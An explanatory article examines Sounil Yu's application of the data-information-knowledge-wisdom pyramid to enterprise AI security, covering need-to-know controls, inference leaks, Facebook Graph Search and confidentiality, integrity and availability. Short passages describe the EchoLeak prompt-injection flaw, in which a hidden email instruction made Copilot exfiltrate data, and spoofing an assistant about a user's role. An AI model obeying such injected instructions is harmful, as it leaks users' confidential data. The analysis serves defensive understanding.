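# Sounil Yu's use of the data, information, knowledge and wisdom pyramid to frame AI security

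## What is the DIKW pyramid, and how does Sounil Yu apply it to AI?

The DIKW pyramid stacks data, information, knowledge and wisdom, with each layer adding context to the one below. It comes from information science and management and took its familiar form in the late 1980s. Sounil Yu, an American security practitioner, has applied it since at least February 2024 to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Yu argues that these models work with knowledge, while most of the security controls organisations have protect data and information.

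### Yu and Knostic

While he was Chief Security Scientist at Bank of America, Yu grew tired of vendors describing their products in overlapping or inconsistent terms, he recalls in the Black Hat MEA interview *Bringing clarity to chaos*. To compare the products, he created the Cyber Defense Matrix, a grid that plots five kinds of asset (devices, applications, networks, data, users) against the five original functions of the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Every product fits somewhere in the 25 boxes, and an empty box indicates a possible gap. Yu published a book on the matrix in 2021. He also headed information security at JupiterOne, and in 2023 he and Gadi Evron founded Knostic.

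Knostic has changed its business since then. In 2024 it called itself the first provider of "need-to-know access controls for Generative AI". Its example was an intern who asks a chatbot about expected layoffs and gets the same answer as the chief executive. Evron wrote in that announcement that he and Yu had reached a "conceptual breakthrough", namely that companies could adopt language models safely only with "knowledge-level controls" that take business context into account. In March 2025 the company raised $11 million to add these controls to Microsoft 365 Copilot and the workplace search tool Glean, according to SiliconANGLE's *Knostic raises $11M to strengthen enterprise AI security with need-to-know access controls* (2025).

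Knostic's home page in November 2026, *Secure Cowork Agents and Coding Assistants*, lists two other products. Kirin blocks unsafe actions by AI agents before they run, and AgentMesh scans the add-ons that agents install. The page no longer mentions need-to-know, and Evron (2026) calls Knostic "an AI agent security company" in a conference biography. When Yu first presented the pyramid argument, he was selling a product that depended on it. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a good reason to want evidence from people with no commercial interest in it.

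### Some security terms

The three classic aims of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see information, integrity means that it is correct and unaltered, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. Access permissions are settings that determine which users can open a given file, folder, site or database. Need-to-know is the rule that people should learn only what their role and task require, regardless of which files they can open. The two often differ. If a payroll spreadsheet is in a folder open to the whole company, every employee has permission to read it, but hardly anyone needs to know what is in it.

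Yu mostly has in mind enterprise AI assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which are language models that answer employees' questions from their organisation's own documents.

### The pyramid before Yu

Historians of the DIKW pyramid usually start with T. S. Eliot, who asked in a 1934 chorus where the wisdom was that people had lost in knowledge, and where the knowledge was that they had lost in information. Van Meter (2020), in *Revising the DIKW Pyramid and the Real Relationship Between Data, Information, Knowledge*, also credits the musician Frank Zappa. The academic versions came in the 1980s, first from Harlan Cleveland and then from systems theorists such as Milan Zeleny (1987) and Russell Ackoff (1989).

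Ackoff's account is the clearest, and Frické (2019) illustrates it in *The Knowledge Pyramid* with an unmanned weather station. The station records a maximum and a minimum temperature every day. These readings are data, symbols that stand for observable properties of the world. If someone asks for the average temperature in July, the answer calculated from the readings is information, which for Ackoff responds to questions beginning with "who", "what", "where", "when" or "how many". Knowledge is know-how, which lets someone turn information into instructions and so control a system. Ackoff had a further layer called understanding, which most later writers drop. He put wisdom, or judgement about what is worth doing, at the top, and thought that people would never be able to hand it over to machines.

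Others applied the pyramid to security and risk before Yu. *Unearthing and Enhancing Intelligence and Wisdom Within the COBIT 5 Governance*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, sorted the work of risk analysts by the same layers. It described knowledge as understanding how to do a risk assessment, and wisdom as the ability to present the results in the right way. Yu's contribution was to assign kinds of software to the layers, and then kinds of security control.

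### Yu's version

In the February 2024 slides *The Limits of Data Security in the Age of LLMs*, Yu kept the four layers and gave examples of each. Databases and websites hold raw data. At the information layer, Google and SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, deal with "what". At the knowledge layer, ChatGPT and Copilot deal with "how". Wisdom, or "why", is left to humans. A second slide pairs each of the three lower layers with a form of security. Yu calls the third knowledge security, which means protecting what someone can conclude from data and information rather than the files and records themselves.

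The slides have no worked example, but Knostic's October 2024 blog post *Merging Mental Models Part 4* does. Its byline is "Admin", so it is unclear whether the wording is Yu's. The table shows the two side by side.

| Layer | Yu's label | Yu's examples | Basis of protection, per Yu | Knostic's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | Why | Humans | None given | Maybe you should wear a jacket |
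| Knowledge | How | ChatGPT, Copilot | Need-to-know | It's freezing |
| Information | What | Google, SharePoint | Patterns, classifications, tags | 32°F |
| Data | Raw data | Databases, websites | Specific files, data stores, sites, repositories | 32 |

By itself, 32 could be an age or a house number. The unit makes it a temperature, and the choice of unit matters because 32 degrees Celsius is a hot day and leads to the opposite advice. To get from 32°F to "it's freezing", a reader has to already know that water freezes at that temperature. Advising somebody to wear a jacket also requires at least a guess that they are about to go outdoors.

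The example does not quite fit the slides. "It's freezing" is a statement of fact and has nothing to do with "how". Advice about jackets looks more like Ackoff's knowledge, which turns information into instructions, than like his wisdom, and any current chatbot will give it, although the slides reserve the top layer for humans. These problems with the top layer matter little to Yu's security argument, which concerns the third layer, but the third layer is also loosely defined. If knowledge means know-how, then a planned layoff or a pending acquisition is not knowledge, yet those are the secrets in Knostic's example of the intern. Yu's argument works better if knowledge means a conclusion that someone reaches by adding context to a record, which is the sense that the blog post implies and that his definition of knowledge security uses.

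### From the matrix to the pyramid

Yu came to the pyramid through his earlier grid, the Cyber Defense Matrix. *Merging Mental Models Part 1*, the first of four posts he wrote for Knostic's blog between April and October 2024, describes how he works. He takes two models from different fields, looks for a point where they connect, and sees whether the combination exposes a gap. He says this finds gaps in the present that point towards potential needs, and insists that it does not predict the future. *Merging Mental Models Part 2* presents the Cyber Defense Matrix as a product of the same method, and recommends adding a second dimension to a list that has grown too long instead of adding more items.

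In *Merging Mental Models Part 3*, Yu laid the OSI model over the network row of his matrix. Network engineers have long used this model to separate communication into seven layers, from the physical cable at the bottom to applications at the top. Yu looked at the box for protecting networks, which contains firewalls. The first commercial firewalls, in the early 1990s, worked at layer 3, which handles the routing of traffic. Protection at layers 3 and 4 was enough until late in that decade, when web applications spread and companies needed firewalls that could inspect traffic at layer 7, the application layer. Yu suggests that someone using both models could have seen the empty space at layer 7 years before those firewalls arrived.

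He then asked whether the other four asset rows might have layers too. The fourth post identifies the DIKW pyramid as the data row's counterpart to OSI, so the five NIST functions apply to every layer of the pyramid. One can ask what it means to protect data, information and knowledge in turn. By this analogy, a file permission is like the early firewall, a sound control at a low layer, and a control on what an assistant may tell a given user is like the later firewall.

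The parallel with the OSI layers is neat but weaker than it looks. Engineers defined each OSI layer's job in a written standard, so a firewall vendor knows what a layer 7 request contains and where to intercept it. Nobody has written a similar standard for how information becomes knowledge. The posts appeared after the slides, so they show how Yu explains the idea, and perhaps only roughly how he came to it.

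### The talks

Yu first showed the slides in Geneva on 19 February 2024, at a workshop on the security and privacy of generative AI held by the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU, 2024). The slides already contained the whole argument, including the claim that controls on data and information will fail for language models. They also listed thirteen phrases that use "knowledge" where one would expect "data", such as knowledge pipelines, knowledge quality and knowledge privacy.

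In December of that year, Yu turned the list into a method, which is the most useful application of the pyramid and requires no theory of knowledge. In *New Paradigms for the Next Era of Security and AI*, a keynote at a conference of the analyst firm KuppingerCole, Yu (2024) said that technology had climbed the pyramid and reached a "knowledge age". He suggested that anyone who struggles to name the problems of AI can start from the known problems of data and replace the word "data" with "knowledge". For example, "data quality" becomes "knowledge quality", which corresponds to hallucination, where a model states falsehoods with confidence. A company can then ask which of its old procedures for data quality still apply.

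By then the pyramid was one of four models in the talk. *Mental Models to Anticipate the Next Stages of the AI and Cybersecurity Revolution* (Yu, 2025), the abstract of a talk at BSides Las Vegas on 5 August 2025, lists nine models. Yu says there that the pyramid, the matrix and the OSI model together reveal "fundamental flaws in data-centric approaches" to leaks through language models. For AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, he uses the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making with military origins. The keynote had made the same division. Yu thus applies the pyramid to what a model may reveal and the OODA loop to what it may do, which is the problem Knostic now sells products for.

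### The case against the pyramid

Information scientists have criticized the model. In *The wisdom hierarchy*, Rowley (2007) compared the definitions in widely read textbooks and found that they usually explain each layer by the one beneath it. A textbook's definition of knowledge, for example, relies on its definition of information, which relies in turn on its definition of data. Rowley found much less agreement about the processes that turn one layer into the next, and little discussion of wisdom. The disagreement about processes makes it harder to build a control at the knowledge layer, because the control has to act at the point where information becomes knowledge.

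Frické (2009), in *The knowledge pyramid*, called the hierarchy "unsound and methodologically undesirable". Frické's main argument is that some information cannot be derived from data. Data describe particular cases, such as one dangerous rattlesnake, but "all rattlesnakes are dangerous" is also information, and no number of particular cases entails it. Frické also argued that there are no raw data, since an observer who sees a voltmeter's needle point to 2 can conclude that the circuit carries two volts only by already accepting some theory about voltmeters. Frické also thought that the pyramid encourages organisations to hoard data in the hope that it will someday turn into something better. Ten years later, Frické reported that the pyramid would now "generally be considered to be unsatisfactory".

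Van Meter objects to the pyramid shape because it implies that more data must bring more wisdom, just as a wider base supports a larger top. False data may instead leave people knowing less than before. Van Meter would replace the pyramid with a Venn diagram.

Some of this criticism doesn't hurt Yu. He doesn't need wisdom to grow out of databases, and the point about rattlesnakes even helps him, because if a conclusion always contains something that was not in the records, restricting access to the records could never fully protect the conclusion. Frické's alternative in the 2009 paper is more damaging. It treats information and knowledge as "weak knowledge", roughly true belief without any demand for justification, which removes the line between the second and third layers. Yu's scheme needs that line to separate SharePoint from Copilot. On Frické's view, both systems handle the same kind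 of content, and Copilot is just much quicker at finding and combining it. Yu could probably accept that and keep his practical worry, but it would then be a worry about speed and reach, and he would have to drop the claim that language models work with a different kind of content.

Yu has not replied to these critics directly, but he has a general answer, borrowed from the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, but some are useful." He quoted it in the 2024 keynote, adding that not every mental model works and that people should therefore carry many. He quoted it again in the interview with Black Hat MEA, about his own matrix. In the first of the blog posts, Yu concedes that a model can become a "mental jail". Goldberg, a colleague at Knostic, reports in *How Mental Models are Transforming AI Chaos into Clarity* that Yu warned of "model-induced blindness" in the Las Vegas talk.

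This is a good enough defence of using the pyramid as a source of questions. Nobody has to settle what knowledge is before asking what a knowledge-quality problem would look like, and the question about hallucination was worth asking. But the defence doesn't support the slide's claim that data and information controls "will fail in the age of LLMs". That claim is a prediction about how software behaves in real companies, and a model that Yu himself grants is wrong cannot be the evidence for it. Yu gives a similar caution about the firewall story, where he says that not every box that a merged model reveals is "commercially practical or necessary", and that the demand for some of them may never come.

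## Why does Yu think data controls fail for language models?

Yu's main reason is that tighter data controls reduce the harm from language models only by making the models less useful. He spends a few minutes on this argument in the December 2024 keynote, which covers it more fully than the Geneva slides.

### The argument in steps

Yu did not number the steps, but they come in roughly this order:

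1. The familiar problems of data, such as quality, privacy, security and governance, recur at the knowledge layer.
2. An organisation's people and process controls for data still work there, but its technical controls do not.
3. An assistant flattens the organisation's knowledge, so employees can reach much more of it, including things that could do harm.
4. Restricting files, or classifying them more strictly, narrows the base of the pyramid and so shrinks the useful knowledge above it.
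5. Knowledge therefore needs controls of its own, based on need-to-know.

People and process controls define who is responsible for a problem and what procedure they follow, while technical controls are software, such as access permissions. Yu thinks the roles a company set up for data quality can also cover hallucination, but the software cannot. A program that checks whether every date in a database is a real date cannot tell whether a chatbot's paragraph is true. Yu supports the claim that technical controls don't carry over with this case and one about Facebook, which is little evidence for a general claim.

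In the third step, Yu compares an assistant to a flat network, which has no internal barriers, so anyone who gets in can reach every machine. Employees can immediately get the status of a project or the notes of a meeting, but they can just as easily get things that are hazardous to the company. In *AI Discretion*, a post on Knostic's blog, Milovanovic reports Yu's estimate that this problem stalls deployments of Copilot and other AI tools at 70% of enterprises, but gives no basis for the figure.

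The fourth step matters most. Companies that notice the problem usually fix their permissions or classify their information, which Yu describes as squeezing the bottom of the pyramid. A narrower base supports less knowledge, so the model becomes less valuable as well as less harmful.

Yu predicts from this that data controls "will fail", but on the next slide, headed "Conclusion", he writes only that anything other than knowledge-centric controls "will be suboptimal". The trade-off between harm and utility supports the weaker wording, because a control that reduces both is suboptimal but hasn't failed. To support the stronger claim, Yu needs a case in which every permission and label is correct and the secret is still disclosed.

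### The layoffs example

In an example from Knostic, Milovanovic imagines a company that is planning layoffs and has restricted access to the sensitive documents. Employees can still see that HR keeps holding meetings, that the company is ordering less equipment, and that somebody has updated the floor plans. Nobody has labelled these records as sensitive, and there is no obvious reason to, since people need them for ordinary work.

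Layoffs would explain all three records, though each also has an ordinary explanation. HR may be discussing annual reviews, last year's laptops may still be fine, and the new floor plan may be for a kitchen. An employee could always have worked this out by hand, but only by finding the records in three systems and thinking to compare them. An assistant might do it in seconds when asked a vague question about what is changing in the department. Its answer would be a guess and could be wrong, but a good guess about layoffs would still be a leak.

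In the pyramid's terms, the three records are data and information, and the planned layoff is knowledge. No single file contains that knowledge, so the company can't protect it by changing a file's permissions. Restricting access to the floor plans would inconvenience the people who use them and leave the other two clues available.

The same blog post has another layoffs example that supports Yu much less. A user can open a SharePoint folder of strategic planning documents, and the assistant brings up the layoffs described inside. The company could prevent this by restricting access to the folder. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article on an IT news site, treats oversharing in general as a permissions problem. In its example, a finance analyst asks Copilot to summarise compensation trends and gets a spreadsheet of bonuses, which she had always had permission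 to open but had never looked for. The article blames ordinary causes such as groups that include the whole company, sharing links that never expire, and people who change jobs and keep their old access. Fixing permissions is the right remedy for leaks like these, and they seem to be what people usually complain about with Copilot, so Yu's stronger claim has to rest on cases like the floor plans.

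### Facebook Graph Search

Yu's example in the keynote is Graph Search, a Facebook feature that let people search for combinations of attributes, such as friends in New York who like Jay-Z. Yu says it exposed what people had in common with their friends, from favourite restaurants to sexual orientation and voting patterns. He calls this a violation of knowledge privacy rather than data privacy, and says "no technical controls" at the data level could have affected what people inferred.

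Yu places the launch of Graph Search "about 15, 20 years ago", but Facebook opened the beta on 15 January 2013, less than twelve years before the keynote (Engadget, *Facebook launching 'Graph Search' personalized social search engine, beta starts today (video)*, 2013). Everyone using Facebook in US English had it by 7 August that year, according to an update to Stocky and Rasmussen's launch post, *Introducing Graph Search Beta* (2013). The dating error is harmless, but his claim about controls is also wrong as it stands.

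Users had several controls over what Graph Search revealed. It returned only what the searcher could already see elsewhere on Facebook. Writing for the company in *Protecting Your Privacy in Graph Search*, Richter (2013) explained that users could choose an audience for each item they owned, such as the public, friends, or nobody else. The friend list and each category of likes had their own settings. If someone showed their likes only to friends, a stranger searching by those likes wouldn't find them. The most alarming searches didn't always involve an inference. Global Voices' *Facebook's Graph Search* (2013) highlighted a search for Islamic men in Tehran who are interested in men. The search could be dangerous for those men, but it matched what they had entered in their own profiles, and they could have hidden the entry.

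But the digital-rights group EFF found that people who had set everything to "Friends" could still appear in strangers' results because of their relatives' settings. One such search was for family members of people who live in China and like Falun Gong, a movement that the Chinese state persecutes. If your sister fit that description and showed her relationship to you publicly, you would still appear in the results even if you had hidden it. Facebook advised users to ask friends to limit who could see their friend lists. This is a fair example of what Yu has in mind, since the records that lead to a damaging conclusion about one person belong to someone else.

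EFF wanted Facebook to let people opt out of search results, and suggested letting them choose whose results they appear in. Both would limit answers while leaving the underlying records unchanged, which is close to what Yu recommends. Facebook had once offered a similar setting that let users keep their names out of search, but withdrew it even for those already using it, according to EPIC's *Facebook Removes Crucial Privacy Setting for Users’ Names* (2013). Graph Search therefore gives Yu's argument some support. Data-level settings protected people from many searches but not from those that went through someone else's profile, and a control on the results would have covered those too.

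### What restricting files costs

Copilot's access to data is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions", according to Microsoft, much as Graph Search was limited to what the searcher could already see. If a company closes the HR folder to its interns, their Copilot loses access to it, but the HR director's is unaffected. Yu's squeezed pyramid has a single base for the whole organisation, whereas with Copilot each employee in effect has their own pyramid, and tightening a permission narrows only the pyramids of those who lose access. If the interns didn't need to know what was in the folder, they have lost little that they should have had.

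The loss isn't zero, because documents mix sensitive and harmless content. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), which introduced a test of whether models respect access rights, gives the example of a document containing performance reports from several departments. Each manager should see only the reports on their own staff. If the company filters whole documents, a manager's assistant either can't read the reports that manager is entitled to see, or can also read those about other departments. Splitting every document into separately protected pieces would solve this, but Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, consider that infeasible for large organisations, which may have millions of documents.

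Yu's picture better fits another common measure, which is to exclude entire SharePoint sites from Copilot. Microsoft lets administrators do this so that employees can still open the files but Copilot can't find them. Petri recommends doing it temporarily for HR, finance, legal and similar sites while a company cleans up its permissions. The base of the pyramid then narrows for everybody, including the HR director, who is entitled to ask about the HR files. This result is called "undersharing" in a podcast episode with Yu from the series Security You Should Know.

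The fourth step is therefore true of blunt exclusions, partly true of mixed documents, and mostly false of ordinary permissions. This weakens the argument from lost usefulness but does not affect the layoffs example, where the employee has permission to see every record and a legitimate use for each.

### The inference problem

Database researchers have for decades studied this difficulty, which they call the inference problem. Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, illustrate it with an electrical engineering department that has one female professor. The database gives out only salary totals, but a user can ask for the total for all the professors and the total for the men, then subtract to find her salary. If the totals are $400,000 and $310,000, say, she earns $90,000.

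Refusing any query that covers fewer than some minimum number of people, k, isn't enough to protect one person's data, because a user who knows the total for all N people in the database can ask for the total without that person and subtract. To keep that person's data secret, the system therefore also has to refuse queries that cover more than N − k people, although totals over so many people are harmless in themselves. Denning and Schlorer write that until the late 1970s every conceivable control seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or impractical to build. By 1983 they were more hopeful, but they still expected higher security to bring a greater loss of information and higher cost.

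Military databases had a version of this problem closer to the layoffs example. At a 1991 workshop (*Research Directions in Database Security IV*, edited by Burns, 1993), a researcher who had reviewed many classification guides reported that individual cargo movements were unclassified but the plan behind them was classified. Anyone who saw enough of the movements could presumably work out the plan. The guides also made some sets of army records secret only if they contained more than five records. Some participants objected that the information people could infer from the records needed protecting, not the records themselves. Their view is close to Yu's definition of knowledge security, which came more than thirty years later.

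Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) give the clearest statement of the point Yu needs. Their report for the US National Computer Security Center, *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, explains that leaks by inference differ from other security problems because nobody has to break through a security mechanism. Authorised users can infer a secret even when the permissions work. Yu mentions none of this literature in the keynote or the slides. It supports his stronger claim better than the pyramid does, and it shows that the problem existed before language models.

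Language models do make the problem worse. Many researchers simplified it by assuming that users would draw only on what was in the database, but Ashby and colleagues warned that real adversaries also use common knowledge and common sense. A language model can draw on a great deal of both, including roughly what companies do before layoffs. It also combines the information itself. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) points out that no formal specification describes how a neural network combines its sources, that AI agents may find new sources as they work, and that the person asking may not know which sources contributed to the answer. Tallam, who works for an AI vendor, considers the problem unsolved in the general case. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and also list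 limits on what agents may combine among the main gaps in current designs.

Researchers with no product to sell have also reached Yu's conclusion. Srivastav and colleagues, at a German research centre for information security, argue that controlling which documents a user can fetch "no longer suffices", because models produce conclusions that may not appear in any source. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how people react to what models infer about them, similarly argues that limiting the personal data that goes into a model can't fully control what it infers, partly because users struggle to foresee the inferences.

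### Controls on answers

Knostic's remedy has two parts, which Milovanovic keeps separate: a policy decision about what a person in a given role should know, and enforcement, which makes the assistant keep to that decision. Milovanovic criticizes most existing systems for going straight to enforcement, with rigid permissions that nobody has derived from what people need.

Knostic arrives at these decisions by running simulated questions for different roles. It asks, for example, whether an HR coordinator can get at the product roadmap and whether a marketing intern should know next quarter's earnings targets. The answers help a company write a need-to-know policy for each department. Guardrails then enforce the policy by limiting what the assistant tells each user, although the assistant itself may read widely. Knostic's slogan for this is that finance staff see numbers and interns see abstracts.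 Srivastav and colleagues propose much the same division, in which the model reads everything and gives a vaguer or more detailed answer depending on the user's role.

For the layoffs, this has a clear advantage over permissions because the company doesn't have to guess which combinations of harmless files might reveal the plan. It can decide that only HR and senior management may get answers about layoffs, whatever records the answers come from. Somebody still has to make that decision, and software is poorly suited to it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) gives the example of a clinic, where US health privacy law may limit who can see a patient's record but doesn't specify which nurse should, so an accountable person or body has to decide.

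In practice, the remedy depends more on data controls than Yu's argument implies. According to Knostic's *Real-Time Knowledge Controls*, the product determines need-to-know by checking permissions, Microsoft's sensitivity labels and custom rules, and it adjusts access controls when it finds overshared content. Permissions and labels belong to the two lower layers of Yu's pyramid, so the product still needs the controls at those layers to be reasonably accurate.

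Letting the assistant read everything is also risky. Milovanovic writes that controls on output mean companies can trust an AI with "full data access", but the guardrail then has to work every time, because the assistant could reveal any document it has read. Withholding a document from the assistant removes that risk. Petri describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that Microsoft has since patched, which let an attacker hide instructions in an ordinary email and have Copilot send out sensitive data from the user's context. Permissions limited the damage to what that user could open. A similar attack might reach much further if the assistant had full data access behind a guardrail.

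Controls on answers also face the inference problem. An employee who may not ask about layoffs can ask how often HR has met this month, then whether equipment orders are down, then for the latest floor plan. Each answer is harmless, and the employee draws the conclusion without the assistant's help. Milovanovic's solution is to monitor for a series of probing questions, which Yu calls "dancing around". Denning and Schlorer described similar controls for databases, which record past queries and check whether a new answer would reveal protected information when combined with earlier ones. Arithmetic can identify the dangerous combinations in a salary database, but not among answers about HR meetings and floor plans. The assistant also cannot track what people learn elsewhere. An employee who hears about the HR meetings over lunch needs to ask only the other two questions. A speaker at the 1991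 workshop had already noted that some of what users reason from is never in the database.

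## What do confidentiality, integrity and availability mean at each layer?

The controls that Yu's slides name for the three lower layers all concern confidentiality, only one of the three aims. Yu does not appear to have explained what all three mean at each layer. Knostic's *AI Data Security* (2026) comes closest. According to a third-party summary, it reinterprets the aims for AI systems as a whole and adds a fourth, auditability, but doesn't apply them to each layer of the pyramid.

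The table below uses the example of a company secretly planning to merge with a competitor. Milovanovic suggests that an assistant might work out such a plan from meeting schedules and budget updates, even if the company has restricted access to the merger documents. The four cells marked with Yu's name use his material, and the other eight are a reconstruction that extends his definitions.

| Layer | In the merger | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
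|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | Whether to go ahead, and whom to tell | Outsiders don't learn what the board is considering | The right people decide, for reasons they can defend | Someone with authority can decide, or call a halt, in time |
| Knowledge | A merger is coming | Yu: need-to-know | Yu: no hallucination | People whose work depends on the merger find out about it |
| Information | A report labelled confidential | Yu: patterns, classifications, tags | The label, date and version are correct | People can find and read the report |
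| Data | Calendar entries and budget lines | Yu: specific files, data stores, sites, repositories | Nobody has altered the entries | The calendar and finance systems are running |

Even Yu's four cells involve some interpretation, because he lists the three in the confidentiality column under the general heading of security and calls hallucination a problem of "knowledge quality", without using the word integrity. The data and information rows also overlap. By the standard of Knostic's temperature example, a calendar entry with a name, a time and a place already has enough context to be information. Milovanovic treats files as data and reports as information. That division is rough but good enough here, since companies have working controls for both.

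### Confidentiality

At the data layer, the company restricts access to the finance director's calendar and the budget folder. At the information layer, it labels the due diligence report, which covers the other company's finances and liabilities, and software stops people from emailing out anything with that label. Need-to-know applies to a fact rather than an object such as a folder or report, so the company has to say who may learn about the merger by any route. People who work on mergers already keep a list of those who are in on the deal, and it applies to conversations in the canteen as well as files in SharePoint.

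An assistant could reveal the merger in two ways, which Knostic calls retrieval exposure and inference exposure. In retrieval exposure, the assistant builds its answer from content the user has no right to see, such as a paragraph of the due diligence report. A correct permission or label could prevent this. In inference exposure, as in the layoffs example, the answer reveals the secret even though the user sees none of the report. Coalition for Secure AI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* lists the "semantic mosaic effect" as one of two problems with "no proven fix yet". The mosaic effect is an older term for this kind of inference from individually harmless pieces of information.

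An assistant can reveal a confidential conclusion without stating it. Suppose an analyst asks every month whether any mergers are planned. The assistant normally says no, but this month it says that it can't discuss the subject, so the analyst now knows that a merger is planned. A stricter test of confidentiality requires the analyst to get the same answer whether or not there is a merger. To pass it, the assistant has to refuse the question every month, even when no merger is planned.

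This strictness can also harm people who aren't trying to uncover secrets. Suppose a facilities manager asks whether to renew the lease on a second office for five years. The secret merger would leave the company with more offices than it needs, so good advice has to take it into account. If the assistant ignores the merger, it gives bad advice, but if it recommends a shorter lease, it hints at the merger. Confidentiality can therefore conflict directly with integrity at the knowledge layer, because withholding a conclusion can make someone's other conclusions wrong, whereas withholding a file leaves other files unchanged.

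### Integrity

In the narrow sense, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, prefers a broader sense, in which data should be correct from collection to deletion. In *The Age of Integrity*, he counts any system that fails to guarantee accurate data as an integrity breach, even if nobody manipulated anything. Hallucination is an integrity failure in this broad sense, which is why Yu's "knowledge quality" is in the integrity column. It wouldn't belong there in the narrow sense, because a model that hallucinates hasn't altered any data.

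Integrity can fail at one layer while the layers below it are sound. In 1999 NASA lost the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's software expected newton-seconds. The Schneier on Security essay *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, classes this as a processing failure. In the pyramid's terms, the data were intact but the information was wrong, because the numbers had been separated from their unit. Integrity can also fail one layer up, at knowledge. The company's budget may be accurate to the cent and correctly label a payment as advisers' fees, but an assistant that infers a merger from the payment is wrong if the advisers are there to refinance a loan.

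Logicians call an argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and integrity at the knowledge layer needs both. Hallucination is mostly a failure to meet the second condition. Cloud Security Alliance's *What If AI Knew When to Say “I Don’t Know”* describes it as "assertion without sufficient justification". A model can assign a high probability to each next word and still produce a paragraph that is wrong as a whole. Under this definition, a control can check whether the company's records support the answer. It also means that if the assistant announces the merger without grounds and happens to be right, its answer is both a hallucination and a leak.

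The premises can also be false. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a Schneier on Security essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, argues that fixing hallucination is "insufficient", because a model can interpret its inputs accurately and still produce corrupt output. If someone plants a forged budget in a shared folder, a faithful summary of it will be false. Raghavan and Schneier want "semantic integrity", meaning that people should be able to verify a system's interpretations as well as its data. They don't claim to know how, and ask, "How do you checksum a thought?" A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. It can show that the budget is the one the finance team saved, but it can't confirm an interpretation, such as that the budget implies a merger.

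### Schneier's case for putting integrity first

Schneier thinks integrity is now the most important of the three aims. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, also written with Ottenheimer, supports this with a short history. Availability came first in the 1990s, when organisations rushed to put material online. Confidentiality took over as e-commerce and social platforms filled up with personal data. Schneier and Ottenheimer say AI agents will make integrity "paramount". Schneier's other argument is that most attacks are attacks on integrity. Examples include prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, and putting stickers on road signs to fool self-driving cars.

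Yu puts more emphasis on confidentiality. He defines knowledge security by need-to-know, and the security harms he describes are mostly disclosures. He lists the phrases "knowledge quality" and "knowledge provenance", but hallucination is the only integrity problem he discusses. His layers show how much context something has, while Schneier and Ottenheimer's run from hardware through file systems and applications up to the user interface and show where in a machine an error might enter. A company investigating a false answer about the merger could use Yu's layers to ask whether the number, the label or the conclusion was wrong, and then use Schneier and Ottenheimer's to find where the error got in.

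Schneier and Ottenheimer's definition of integrity overlaps with Yu's need-to-know because it includes "contextual integrity", the principle that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. A smart speaker that uses family conversations to build advertising profiles violates those norms, however accurate the profiles are. By the same standard, an assistant that gives an intern details of a merger that the intern has no need to know violates integrity, even if the details are true. This definition counts part of what most people would call confidentiality as integrity, so the claim that integrity matters most is less informative.

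The argument from attacks is better. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier, allowed hidden instructions to corrupt what the assistant was doing, which led to a loss of confidentiality. Knowledge-layer controls are exposed to the same problem. If an attacker gets the system to identify an intern as the finance director, it may show the intern information meant for the director, even if it applies the need-to-know policy correctly. Confidentiality depends on integrity whenever someone is attacking the assistant.

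But Yu worries mainly about leaks that happen without an attacker. When an assistant works out the merger from accurate calendar entries, nobody has tampered with anything and the reasoning is sound. Better integrity would make that leak worse, because the employee would have more reason to believe the answer. Schneier's priority therefore suits agents that read untrusted material from the web, and Yu's suits assistants that read a company's own files, though many assistants read both.

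### Availability

For Schneier and Ottenheimer, availability means that systems are running. That is enough for the calendar and the finance software, but an assistant can be running and still be no help. Knostic extends availability to cover models whose performance has worsened because of hostile inputs or because the data have drifted from what the model learned. Security You Should Know's *Stopping AI Oversharing with Knostic* (2025) warns about a different failure, undersharing, in which people don't get what they need to do their jobs.

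Undersharing is harder to notice than an outage. Suppose a lawyer on the merger team asks the assistant for every contract that the other party could cancel if the company changes hands. There are eleven, but the assistant finds only three because the company has excluded most of the legal department's files from it. The lawyer gets a fluent answer with no error message and has no reason to doubt it. This is also an integrity failure, because Schneier and Ottenheimer count completeness as part of integrity. Milovanovic gives a related example from model training. Removing race and gender from a dataset makes it harder for an auditor to check whether the model treats groups fairly, even though it may look cautious.

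Need-to-know normally sets only a maximum on what employees can see, but preventing undersharing requires a minimum as well. In Knostic's product announcement, Evron included both, writing that employees should "see everything they need" within their need-to-know boundaries. The minimum is harder to enforce because a reviewer can't recognise an incomplete answer without knowing what the complete one would have been, whereas a leaked answer remains in a log where somebody can find and recognise it.

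### Judgement and the wisdom layer

Yu doesn't name a "wisdom security" in his slides and leaves the top layer to humans, so the top row of the table is the most speculative. Its confidentiality cell barely differs from the one below, since a board's decision is another fact that people may or may not learn. The top layer is distinct in that it sets the rules for the layer below. Somebody has to judge who should know about the merger, and the need-to-know list records the result. Someone who knows about the merger also has to judge whether to tell the facilities manager about it or find another reason to delay the lease.

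Yu has said more about judgement in talks and articles that don't tie it to the top of the pyramid. In *Building Guardrails for Autonomic Security in 2024*, he compared letting the AI of that time make and act on decisions to letting a five-year-old drive a car. He thought letting the child drive would be reasonable only somewhere like an amusement park, where guardrails limit where the car can go.

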